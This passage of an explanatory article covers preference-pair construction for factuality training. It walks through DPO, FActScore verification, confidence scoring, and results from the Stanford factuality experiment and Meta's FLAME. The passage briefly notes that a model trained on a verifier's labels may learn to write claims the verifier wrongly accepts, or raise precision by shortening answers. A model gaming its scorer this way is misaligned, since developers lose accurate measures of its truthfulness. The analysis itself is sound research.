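# Building preference pairs without human labels: external checks, model confidence and their trade-offs

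## How a preference pair is built without a human judge

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers train language models on such pairs after pretraining and, usually, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read both answers and choose the better one. Researchers have also found ways to mark the better answer automatically, most often with the aim of reducing false statements. A program either checks each answer against outside knowledge, such as an encyclopedia, or measures the model's confidence in what it wrote.

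Pairs are popular partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. Pairs also suit training for factual accuracy, for a reason that Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* with the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but imitation training penalises it heavily if the training text words the answer differently. It penalises a model less for spreading its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones. A comparison can favour the true answer however it is worded.

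But someone has to know which answer is true, and checking by hand is expensive. Tian and colleagues, citing *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), report that professional fact-checkers needed about 9 minutes for one machine-written biography, and that labels for 505 biographies cost about 2,000 US dollars. The biographies contained between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information on average. At those rates, checking ten answers to each of 300 prompts would take 450 hours and cost some 12,000 dollars. Every new model would require new labels, because each label applies only to the answer that was checked. Human checkers also disagree on some labels. When Min and colleagues gave the same biographies to two checkers, the checkers agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on which system had written the text.

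### The common procedure

The automatic procedure starts from a list of prompts without answers, such as requests for biographies. The policy (the model being trained) writes several answers to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A scoring program gives each answer a truthfulness score. It then compares every two answers to the same prompt, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred and the other as rejected, and drops the pair if the scores tie. Ten answers to a prompt make 45 pairs if none tie, and $m$ prompts with $n$ answers each yield $m \cdot n(n-1)/2 - k$ pairs, where $k$ is the number of ties. The last step is to train the policy on these pairs. The finished model then answers prompts without using the scoring program or looking anything up.

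In some experiments, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five answers per prompt and paired only the best with the worst. This gives one pair per prompt instead of ten, but it avoids pairs with nearly equal scores, where a small scoring error can change which answer is labelled as preferred.

### From marks to probabilities

To learn from the marks, a training method needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

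$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The left-hand side is the probability that the comparison favours $y_w$. The reward $r$ is a measure of quality that nobody observes directly, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and if the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73.

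Older methods first trained a separate model to estimate $r$ and then trained the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from a frozen copy of itself. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. They start from a known result: the best policy for that older objective multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

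$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the frozen copy. Their log-ratio, $h(y)$, is positive if the policy now gives the answer a higher probability than the frozen copy does, and negative if it gives a lower one. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the frozen copy.

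The loss pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. The preferred answer can still become less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 and −8 give a loss of about 0.31, and so do −5 and −15, where the preferred answer has become much less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is not always harmful, but it can persist. In one experiment in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 percent of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the next three. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair, which may not have been scored for truth.

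### What the score measures

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements. Min and colleagues found that sentences from the version of ChatGPT available at the time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Scoring programs therefore usually begin by splitting the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951."

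A reference-based signal compares the answer with something outside the model: an encyclopedia, web results, a source document, or the known solution of a mathematics problem. For a biography, a verifier (a program, often itself a language model) looks at passages on the subject and decides whether they support each claim. The answer's score is then its factual precision, the share of its claims that have support:

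$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

$A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in answer $y$, $|A_y|$ is the number of claims, $C$ is the outside source, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong birth year counts as much as a wrong profession.

Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. An answer with two claims, both supported, scores 1.0, while an answer with 38 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.95. Detail, measured as the number of supported claims, has to be tracked separately. An abstention, where the model declines to answer, has no claims to score. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting precision with the abstention rate and the average number of claims.

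A reference-free signal uses no outside text, only models' own outputs or probabilities. One version turns each claim in a text into a question and has a model answer it many times. The confidence in a claim is the share of samples that agree on the most common answer, and the text's score is the average confidence over all its claims. Other versions ask a model to judge its own claims, or measure how much several complete answers agree. A model other than the policy may still split the text into claims and rephrase them as questions, as GPT-3.5 did for Tian and colleagues.

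The word "reference" also has an unrelated use in the training literature. The frozen copy of the model in the DPO loss is usually called the "reference model", hence the subscript in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. "Starting model" is a clearer name, because the copy holds no facts to check answers against. In the full title of *SimPO*, "reference-free" means only that the loss doesn't use this frozen copy. Meng and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the policy's average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one) and require the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. They still used a separate scoring model, PairRM, to choose the best and worst answers for each pair. An experiment that scores answers by confidence and then trains with DPO uses both a reference-free signal and a reference model.

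### Why the order is enough

The DPO loss uses only one result from the scoring step, which is the label showing which answer in the pair is preferred. The scores can therefore be wrong for every answer and still produce correct pairs, as long as they put the answers in the right order.

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $a$ of false claims and rejects a share $b$ of true ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the standard names for these, the false-positive and false-negative rates. In an answer whose true precision is $p$, a share $1-b$ of the true claims passes, along with a share $a$ of the false ones. On average the answer scores

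$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

This is linear in $p$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both answers and add up to less than 1, the truer answer has the higher average score. With $a = b = 0.1$, precisions of 0.6 and 0.8 give average scores of 0.58 and 0.74. If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the score carries no information about truth, and if they add up to more than 1, the falser answer has the higher average score.

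There is some evidence that training behaves as this formula suggests. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning from a faulty checker and found that errors mainly slow learning when $1-a-b$ is positive, but the model gets worse when it is negative. They found the same boundary in experiments with a small model writing Python code and deliberately added errors. This kind of training draws fresh answers in every round, so random errors probably have more chance to cancel out than they do in a fixed set of pairs.

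A verifier's random errors can also reverse a single pair. Suppose two answers contain 30 claims each, with true precisions of 0.8 and 0.7, and the verifier has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each claim. By a rough calculation, it would prefer the less accurate answer about 10% of the time and score the two equally about as often. Such errors weaken the training signal but don't bias it in a particular direction.

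Unequal error rates are a more serious problem. In an invented example, one answer keeps to the well-documented part of a subject and has a precision of 0.8. The verifier's error rates there are $a = b = 0.1$, so the answer scores 0.74. The other answer has a precision of 0.9 but covers an obscure part of the subject that the encyclopedia barely mentions. There the verifier still accepts a tenth of the false claims but rejects 35 percent of the true ones, so $b = 0.35$ and the score is $0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.9 = 0.595$. The more accurate answer is therefore marked as rejected. Even a flawless answer on the obscure part would score only 0.65 and be rejected. More samples or prompts would not help, because the error consistently favors the well-documented answer, and training would push the policy toward well-documented topics.

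The numbers in this example are invented, but the mechanism is real. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for 3 of them. They also tested automatic verifiers against human checkers, who had put the precision of three systems of the time at 42.5 percent (InstructGPT), 58.3 percent (ChatGPT) and 71.5 percent (PerplexityAI). A verifier based on ChatGPT, working from retrieved Wikipedia passages, gave 47.6, 65.1 and 72.3 percent, which were all too high but in the right order. A verifier based on the smaller LLaMA 7B gave 56.6, 75.4 and 71.6 percent. It overestimated ChatGPT's precision by 17 points and PerplexityAI's by almost nothing, so it wrongly ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI.

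Newer judges have the same weakness. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded two smaller models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. For the judge's grades, $1-a-b$ was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. The study compares whole systems rather than two answers to one prompt, but the arithmetic is the same.

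### The same condition for confidence

A well-calibrated model's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70 percent of the claims to which it gives 70 percent confidence are true. Calibration over a whole test set is not enough to order answers, because a model that gives 70 percent to every claim and is right on 70 percent of them is perfectly calibrated but ties every pair. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes this distinction, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are the errors. The usual measure of the second ability is AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as how often a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Adding the same amount to every confidence ruins calibration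 but doesn't change this ranking or the order of two answers' average confidences.

So a confidence score, like a verifier, can be wrong as long as it is wrong in the same way for both answers. If $a$ is the model's average confidence in false claims and $1-b$ its average confidence in true ones, the formula above still gives an answer of precision $p$ a score of $a + (1-a-b)\,p$. The ranking is correct if both averages are the same for the two answers and the model is more confident in true claims than in false ones. It fails when the model is more confident in one answer's errors than in the other's, for instance because one repeats a widespread myth. If the model is as confident in myths as in facts on some subject, $1-a-b$ is zero and the score there doesn't depend on precision.

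A result from Tian and colleagues fits this account. To measure agreement between sampled answers, they used either a crude word-matching rule or GPT-3.5 to decide which answers meant the same thing. Word matching led to more accurate trained models in all four comparisons. They suspect, but did not separately test, that word matching always erred in one direction while GPT-3.5 erred in both. That would make the pairs built with GPT-3.5 noisier even if its scores were closer to the truth on average.

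## The 2023 Stanford experiment: Wikipedia checks against model confidence

Tian and colleagues, at Stanford University and the University of North Carolina, scored the same answers in two ways, against Wikipedia and by a model's confidence, and trained separate models on the two sets of pairs. The prompts and training method were also the same, so a difference between the trained models should come mostly from the scoring method. They released a preprint in November 2023 and published a revised version, with about twice as many test topics, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

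One task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a well-known person. The conference version used 288 people for training, with ten biographies of each, and 125 others for testing. The other task was to answer medical questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" The training set had six questions on each of 150 conditions, with six answers to each question. The test set had one question on each of 100 other conditions. Llama-1-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, wrote the training answers.

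The preprint's 296 training subjects gave 296 × 45 = 13,320 biography pairs, including ties, and the 288 in the conference version gave 12,960. The 900 medical questions, with 15 pairs each, gave 13,500. The data are less varied than these counts suggest, because each biography can appear in nine pairs and the 12,960 pairs come from only 2,880 biographies.

Before the preference training, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on all the sampled answers, both accurate and inaccurate. Each model learned the format of the task from this supervised step, without any training to favor accurate answers, so the fine-tuned model is the natural baseline.

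### How FActScore checks a claim

The reference-based signal was FActScore, a scoring program by Min and colleagues. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the Stanford experiment) splits the answer into atomic claims. In Min and colleagues' design, the program then divides the subject's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens and, for each claim, retrieves the five that match it best. It gives the claim and these passages to a verifier, asks "True or False?", and compares the probabilities the verifier assigns to the two words.

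How a text is split into claims affects its score. One worked example in the splitting prompt is a sentence about a producer who has worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift. The resulting claims include "Willie Nelson is an artist", which is almost certain to pass and counts as much as any claim about the producer.

Tian and colleagues used a Llama-1-7B verifier, which they describe as fine-tuned for fact-checking. The Llama verifier in Min and colleagues' paper had only general training in following instructions. Min and colleagues' most accurate version adds a second test, which uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely each word of the claim is, and accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. This version's precision estimates were within 1.5 points of the human checkers' estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but about 10 points too low for PerplexityAI, which writes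 from search results.

Averages can be close even when many individual judgements are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Min and colleagues therefore also measured how well the verifier identified individual unsupported claims. They used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if the verifier finds most of the unsupported claims and rarely flags supported ones. The two-test version scored 83.2 on InstructGPT's claims, 70.5 on ChatGPT's and 53.3 on PerplexityAI's. A verifier that rejected every claim would have scored 71.4, 58.3 and 30.9.

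Some of the errors are systematic. Without the second test, the Llama verifier accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian, even with passages from his page in the prompt. Min and colleagues attribute this to an association between names and nationalities. The verifier would repeat such an error in every biography that makes the same claim, so training on the resulting pairs could reinforce the error.

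### How the confidence score works

The reference-free signal starts from the same claims. GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a matching rule groups answers that contain the same words, ignoring very common ones such as "the". Tian and colleagues use the term "maximum confidence" for the share of answers in the largest group.

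They also tried a variant, expected confidence. If the groups contain shares $p_1, \dots, p_k$ of the samples, the claim scores

$$\text{EC} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2.$$

Their example is a model that gives Ma's birth year as 1955 with probability 0.7 and as 1953 with probability 0.3. If the model is well calibrated, each year is also correct with that probability, so a randomly sampled answer is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If the model always gave its most likely answer, it would be right with probability 0.7, which is the maximum confidence.

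Both formulas measure how certain the model is about the question, not whether the samples agree with the claim. Suppose a model writes that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute. The question is still which instrument he plays, and 18 of the 20 sampled answers are the cello. The false claim gets a maximum confidence of 0.9, or an expected confidence of about 0.82. A score based on the share of samples that agree with the claim would be at most 0.1. In one passage, Tian and colleagues describe expected confidence as the confidence of the fact in the original response, but the formula doesn't depend on that fact.

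They said they scored the question to favour answers that raise questions the model usually gets right. A model that says "cello" in 18 of 20 samples will rarely write "flute", so over many claims, its certainty about the question should correlate with the truth of what it writes. The score can therefore steer a model away from subjects on which it is guessing, but it can't penalise a slip on a subject the model knows well. Two biographies that differ only in saying "flute" or "cello" have the same expected score, so if the program samples new answers for each biography, it marks one as preferred by chance.

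Chance also affects the labels of other close pairs. If the true share of the largest group is 0.7, a measurement from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.10. Averaging over 20 claims reduces this to about 0.02 per biography, or 0.03 for the difference between two biographies. Labels for pairs closer than that are not much better than random, and Tian and colleagues kept every pair that did not tie. More samples would reduce this error, but at 20 claims per biography, scoring the 2,880 training biographies already takes more than a million short answers.

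The score is also less informative for medical claims that were turned into yes-or-no questions. Two of the worked examples that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 do this with a symptom. One, for instance, asks whether the signs of breast cancer include a change in the breast's size or shape. With only two possible answers, the largest group always contains at least half the samples. A false symptom would score 0.95 if 19 of 20 samples were "no". It is unclear how many medical claims became yes-or-no questions.

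### Results on the base models

The table gives the averages per answer from the conference version. "Wrong" means that FActScore found no support for the claim. On the medical task, GPT-3.5 also had to judge a claim relevant for it to count as correct. ITI (inference-time intervention) and DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) act while the model generates text, without retraining it. ITI shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct statements, and DoLa contrasts the word predictions of different layers.

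| Model and method | Biographies: precision | Correct | Wrong | Medical: precision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-1-7B** | | | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.696 | 13.54 | 6.54 | 0.600 | 9.96 | 6.86 |
| ITI | 0.730 | 13.68 | 5.24 | 0.538 | 10.25 | 7.96 |
| DoLa | 0.737 | 12.44 | 4.74 | 0.640 | 9.22 | 5.58 |
| FActScore pairs | 0.812 | 14.51 | 3.74 | 0.746 | 12.60 | 4.18 |
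| Maximum-confidence pairs | 0.819 | 9.74 | 2.42 | 0.668 | 11.51 | 5.56 |
| Expected-confidence pairs | 0.790 | 10.84 | 3.28 | 0.641 | 11.52 | 6.56 |
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | | | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.687 | 13.47 | 6.49 | 0.627 | 10.68 | 6.22 |
| ITI | 0.712 | 13.30 | 5.56 | 0.690 | 9.40 | 4.25 |
| DoLa | 0.684 | 13.25 | 6.50 | 0.627 | 9.87 | 6.06 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.774 | 21.41 | 6.30 | 0.619 | 9.61 | 6.69 |
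| FActScore pairs | 0.880 | 19.32 | 2.76 | 0.809 | 13.29 | 2.97 |
| Maximum-confidence pairs | 0.783 | 11.74 | 3.51 | 0.706 | 12.94 | 5.26 |
| Expected-confidence pairs | 0.797 | 12.68 | 3.69 | 0.710 | 12.80 | 5.19 |

Training on FActScore pairs cut the number of wrong claims by 39 to 57 percent relative to supervised fine-tuning and raised the number of correct claims in all four comparisons. The increase in correct claims is a little surprising, since precision doesn't reward detail. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones, so a model could raise its precision just by stopping sooner. That didn't happen here, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which ranked ten answers per prompt with a newer verifier, found that DPO on such pairs led to much shorter answers.

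Confidence pairs produced a more mixed result. On Llama-1 biographies, maximum confidence gave a precision of 0.819, slightly above the 0.812 from FActScore pairs. But it reduced correct claims by 28 percent, from 13.54 to 9.74, while FActScore pairs raised them to 14.51. On Llama-2 biographies, maximum confidence reduced correct claims by 13 percent. The resulting model was barely more precise than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's general assistant trained with human feedback (0.783 against 0.774), and gave about half as many correct claims.

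This loss is roughly what one would expect from the way the score works. Every claim on a subject where the model's confidence is low reduces a biography's average, even if the claim is true. Dates, schools and prizes have many possible answers, so a model can raise its score by leaving them out. The medical answers did not shrink in this way. Confidence pairs added 1.5 to 2.3 correct claims per medical answer but removed few wrong ones. For Llama-1 with expected confidence, they removed only 4 percent of the wrong claims, and precision was 0.641, about the same as the 0.640 from DoLa, which needs no training. Except on the Llama-1 biographies, maximum confidence gave 43 to 50 percent of the precision gain from FActScore pairs.

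### The headline numbers

Tian and colleagues summarised their results as a reduction in error rate relative to Llama-2-Chat, but the figures differ between versions. The preprint gives reductions of 58 percent for biographies and 40 percent for medical questions, which match its table, where the error rates fell from 25.2 to 10.5 percent and from 36.4 to 21.7 percent. The ICLR version gives 53 and 50 percent. In its table, the medical error rate fell from 38.1 to 19.1 percent, which matches the stated 50 percent, but the biography error rate fell from 22.6 to 12.0 percent, a reduction of 47 percent. The abstract may contain a slip, since 53 percent is the share of biography errors that remained.

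The baselines also changed. For Llama-1 biographies, FActScore pairs gave a precision of 0.812 in both versions, but the precision of supervised fine-tuning rose from 0.568 to 0.696, which halved the apparent gain from 24 points to 12. With maximum confidence, precision on Llama-2 biographies fell from 0.846 to 0.783. The preprint's test set had only 59 people and 50 medical conditions. Because results shifted this much between two versions of one experiment, gaps of two or three points in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

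Llama-2-Chat is also an odd baseline, because it is a general assistant and the models compared with it were trained on one task. Compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same task, training on FActScore pairs cut Llama-2's error rate by 62 percent on biographies and 49 percent on medical questions.

### Starting from a chat model

The gains were much smaller when Tian and colleagues applied the same training to Llama-2-Chat. The last row of the table below shows results for models trained on pairs from the other task, so the model that wrote biographies had trained on medical answers and vice versa.

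| Llama-2-Chat with | Biographies: precision | Correct | Wrong | Medical: precision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.774 | 21.41 | 6.30 | 0.619 | 9.61 | 6.69 |
| DoLa | 0.793 | 22.25 | 5.81 | 0.624 | 11.45 | 6.74 |
| FActScore pairs | 0.821 | 20.02 | 4.38 | 0.667 | 11.94 | 6.21 |
| Maximum-confidence pairs | 0.795 | 19.12 | 4.97 | 0.627 | 12.61 | 7.21 |
| Expected-confidence pairs | 0.784 | 18.77 | 5.13 | 0.639 | 11.51 | 6.40 |
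| FActScore pairs, other task | 0.796 | 21.06 | 5.45 | 0.635 | 11.56 | 6.66 |

In the model already trained with human feedback, FActScore pairs added about 5 points of precision on each task, compared with 18 or 19 in the base Llama-2. Maximum-confidence pairs added 2 points on biographies and less than 1 on medical questions, where the number of wrong claims per answer rose. FActScore pairs from the other task did about as well as confidence pairs from the task being tested. This suggests that Wikipedia checks give the better signal, though it may only show that confidence training adds little after human feedback.

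DoLa can also run on top of a model trained on FActScore pairs. On the base models, the combination raised precision by 2 to 4 points in three of four cases and lowered it on Llama-2 biographies, from 0.880 to 0.873.

### What mattered inside the confidence score

Asking questions about whole claims is the expensive part of the procedure because it uses GPT-3.5 twice. Tian and colleagues compared it with a cheaper method that finds named entities with a standard language-processing tool and has Llama-1 fill in each name again from its context. With maximum confidence on Llama-1, the claim-based method reached a precision of 0.819 on biographies, and the name-based method reached 0.742. On medical questions the figures were 0.668 and 0.605, the latter barely above the 0.600 of supervised fine-tuning. This isn't surprising, since medical answers contain few proper names.

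The choice of confidence formula mattered less. Maximum confidence did better than expected confidence on both tasks for Llama-1 and slightly worse on both for Llama-2. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues also tried entropy with 12 samples per question. Entropy measures how widely the samples spread over all the groups. With claims and simple word matching, scoring by the largest group did better than entropy on biographies (0.840 against 0.810) and worse on medical questions (0.673 against 0.711).

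The preprint also compares word matching with GPT-3.5 as ways of deciding which samples agree. Using GPT-3.5 instead of word matching lowered precision by 3 to 5 points in three of the four comparisons and by half a point in the fourth. Word matching consistently makes the model look less certain than it is, for instance by putting "New York" and "New York City" in different groups.

Rewriting claims as questions introduces errors. Min and colleagues had tried something similar for fact-checking and found that many of the questions were too vague. The claim that Samuel Oboh is an architect was turned into a question about his job, and the answer was "Vice President", which is also true. If confidence is measured by how often sampled answers agree, a split between two true answers would make a well-known fact look uncertain.

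### Checks by people and by GPT-4

Tian and colleagues had used FActScore both to make the pairs and to grade the results, so they looked for signs that the training had merely exploited its errors. They hired people through the research platform Prolific to count the facts and errors in 25 answers from each of two Llama-1 models, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one trained on FActScore pairs. Each person got the title of the Wikipedia article to check against.

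By human count, precision on biographies rose from 0.582 before preference training to 0.846 after it, a gain of 26 points. FActScore gave higher figures, 0.669 and 0.921, but nearly the same gain, 25 points. On medical questions, precision rose from 0.662 to 0.838 (18 points) by human count and from 0.534 to 0.806 (27 points) by FActScore. The human counts therefore confirmed the improvement on both tasks, but FActScore overstated it by about half on medical questions. The sample of 25 answers was small, and because people used the same Wikipedia articles as FActScore, their counts could reveal the verifier's errors but not gaps in Wikipedia.

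Nobody checked the confidence-trained models by hand. The only other check was by GPT-4, which counted errors in answers from both kinds of trained model and from the supervised baseline. Its average counts rose and fell with FActScore's. A correlation across six averages is fairly weak evidence, but it makes it less likely that the broad pattern is an artefact of one scoring program.

GPT-4 also compared the fluency of 100 samples with that of the supervised baseline. It judged the expected-confidence model more fluent in 80 percent of cases, the maximum-confidence model in 75 percent, and the model trained on FActScore pairs in only 33 percent. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 about tone, and it rated the FActScore-trained model less conversational than the baseline in 77.5 percent of 40 Llama-1 cases and 65.6 percent of 32 Llama-2 cases. The researchers noticed that this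 model used simpler sentences and fewer casual phrases, and gave facts out of their natural order. For example, its biography of the businessman Mukesh Ambani starts with his company and fortune and mentions his birth only in the third sentence.

The paper's printed samples still contain errors. After training on FActScore pairs, Llama-1 still wrote that Greta Gerwig was nominated for a best-actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in. Its biography of her also lists *Frances Ha* and *Mistress America* twice in five sentences. The confidence-trained model wrongly wrote that she played the title role in a film about Jackie Kennedy.

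### How fair the comparison was

The most obvious problem is that FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the results. A model trained on its labels may learn to write claims that the verifier wrongly accepts, an advantage that a confidence-trained model doesn't have. On the Llama-1 medical task, FActScore pairs beat maximum confidence by 7.8 points, but the human check found that FActScore had overstated a gain on the same task by almost 10 points. If it overstated accuracy more for the model trained on its own labels, the true advantage there could be close to zero. The biography results are more reliable, because the human check and FActScore gave similar estimates of the gain. For Llama-1, the difference in detail on biographies, 14.51 correct claims against 9.74, also looks too large to result from verifier errors.

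Other features of the design worked against confidence, at least for Llama-2. Tian and colleagues took all the confidence samples from Llama-1-7B, even when they were training Llama-2, so Llama-2 learned from the older model's uncertainty and may have been taught to avoid subjects it knew. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-1 also made fewer correct claims after training on confidence pairs, which reflected its own uncertainty. The topics favoured Wikipedia too, because every person and medical condition had an article, as FActScore requires. The experiment therefore didn't test confidence on topics without a good reference, though the main argument for a reference-free signal is that it could work there.

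The "reference-free" method relied on GPT-3.5, a much more capable model than Llama-1-7B, to find the claims and write the questions. GPT-3.5 did not judge whether the claims were true, but the score depended on its reading of the text. The version that used named entities did not need GPT-3.5, but it lost most of the benefit. Precision on Llama-1 biographies rose by 4.6 points over supervised fine-tuning instead of 12.3, and on medical questions by 0.5 instead of 6.8. Some of that loss comes from the cruder method, and a stronger policy model could probably do its own extraction, but the 2023 results don't show a small model improving its accuracy without help.

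All the models had seven billion parameters, and the people in the biographies were well known. Both limits matter especially for confidence, because its usefulness depends on how much the model has learned. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80 percent on the most common subjects to 16 percent on the rarest. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) reran maximum confidence on the same two Llama models and reported better results from having the model judge its claims directly.

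Later work also qualifies the finding that training on one task helped on the other. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used FActScore to build about 2,700 biography pairs each for Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and trained both models with five preference methods, including DPO. Nearly all the methods improved Llama-3's biographies. Its answers to open-ended questions on other subjects improved only slightly, and its answers to short factual questions and to questions with a false premise got worse. The largest drop across the paper's experiments was 8.47 percent.

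Yuan and colleagues then compared the trained Llama-2 models' word choices with those of the original. Changes were almost three times as frequent in biographies as in the open-ended answers, so the training seems to have had little effect outside its own task. They suspected that labeling a whole paragraph gives too little information about which fact is wrong. They therefore had the model judge single claims as true or false many times and, where its judgments varied, paired a correct one with an incorrect one. Adding about 2,000 such pairs raised performance by an average of 3.45 percent across biographies and the other tasks.

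## Meta's FLAME: pairs written with outside knowledge made the model less accurate

In the Stanford experiment, the model wrote both answers in every pair, and the researchers used Wikipedia only to help rank them. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, the University of Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon University, tried using outside knowledge both to rank answers and to write them. The researchers found that ranking the model's own answers made it slightly more accurate, while preferring answers written with looked-up facts made it much less accurate. This happened even though a model makes fewer mistakes when it looks facts up before writing.

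### The pilot on biographies

The pilot used Llama-2-7B to write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 others for testing. Both groups varied in nationality, profession and fame. Five of the 500 served as worked examples in the prompt, and the base model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495. It then wrote a second set with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt.

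Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on each set and then applied DPO with two kinds of pairs. For the first, they ranked the model's own biographies by FActScore, as Tian and colleagues had done. For the second, they always preferred a biography written with retrieval to one the model had written from memory. The trained models had no access to Wikipedia during the test.

| Llama-2-7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
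|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on retrieval-written answers | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own answers ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-written answers preferred over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The biographies written with retrieval scored 16 points higher than the model's own, so most pairs in the second set were probably ordered correctly. Training on those pairs still cut the model's precision from 35.7 to 23.5, so correct ordering is not enough to make a model more accurate.

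Almost all of the drop in accuracy came from added errors. With DPO, the model's biographies had on average 0.8 fewer correct claims and 11.2 more wrong ones than with supervised fine-tuning on answers written with retrieval. That made its output about ten claims longer per biography, although the biographies written with retrieval were no more detailed than the model's own (34.5 claims against 36.4).

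Ranking the model's own answers raised precision by 3.7 points over supervised fine-tuning, far less than the 19 points that Tian and colleagues reported for the same base model. Much of the difference may come from who the biographies were about. Tian and colleagues chose well-known people, and their fine-tuned model already got 69 percent of claims about them right. When the person is obscure, all ten biographies may be mostly guesses, and ranking them can't supply the missing facts.

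### Do unfamiliar facts explain the result?

Lin and colleagues suspect that the retrieved text contained facts the model didn't know. Suppose a biography written with retrieval gives the correct birthplace of a minor actress who barely appeared in the pretraining data, so the model has no link between her name and that town. Training can still make the model more likely to name a specific town when it writes about other obscure people, and that town will usually be wrong. The pilot did not measure which facts were new to the model, so evidence for this explanation has to come from elsewhere.

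In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions and a Google model, PaLM 2-S. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question, and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

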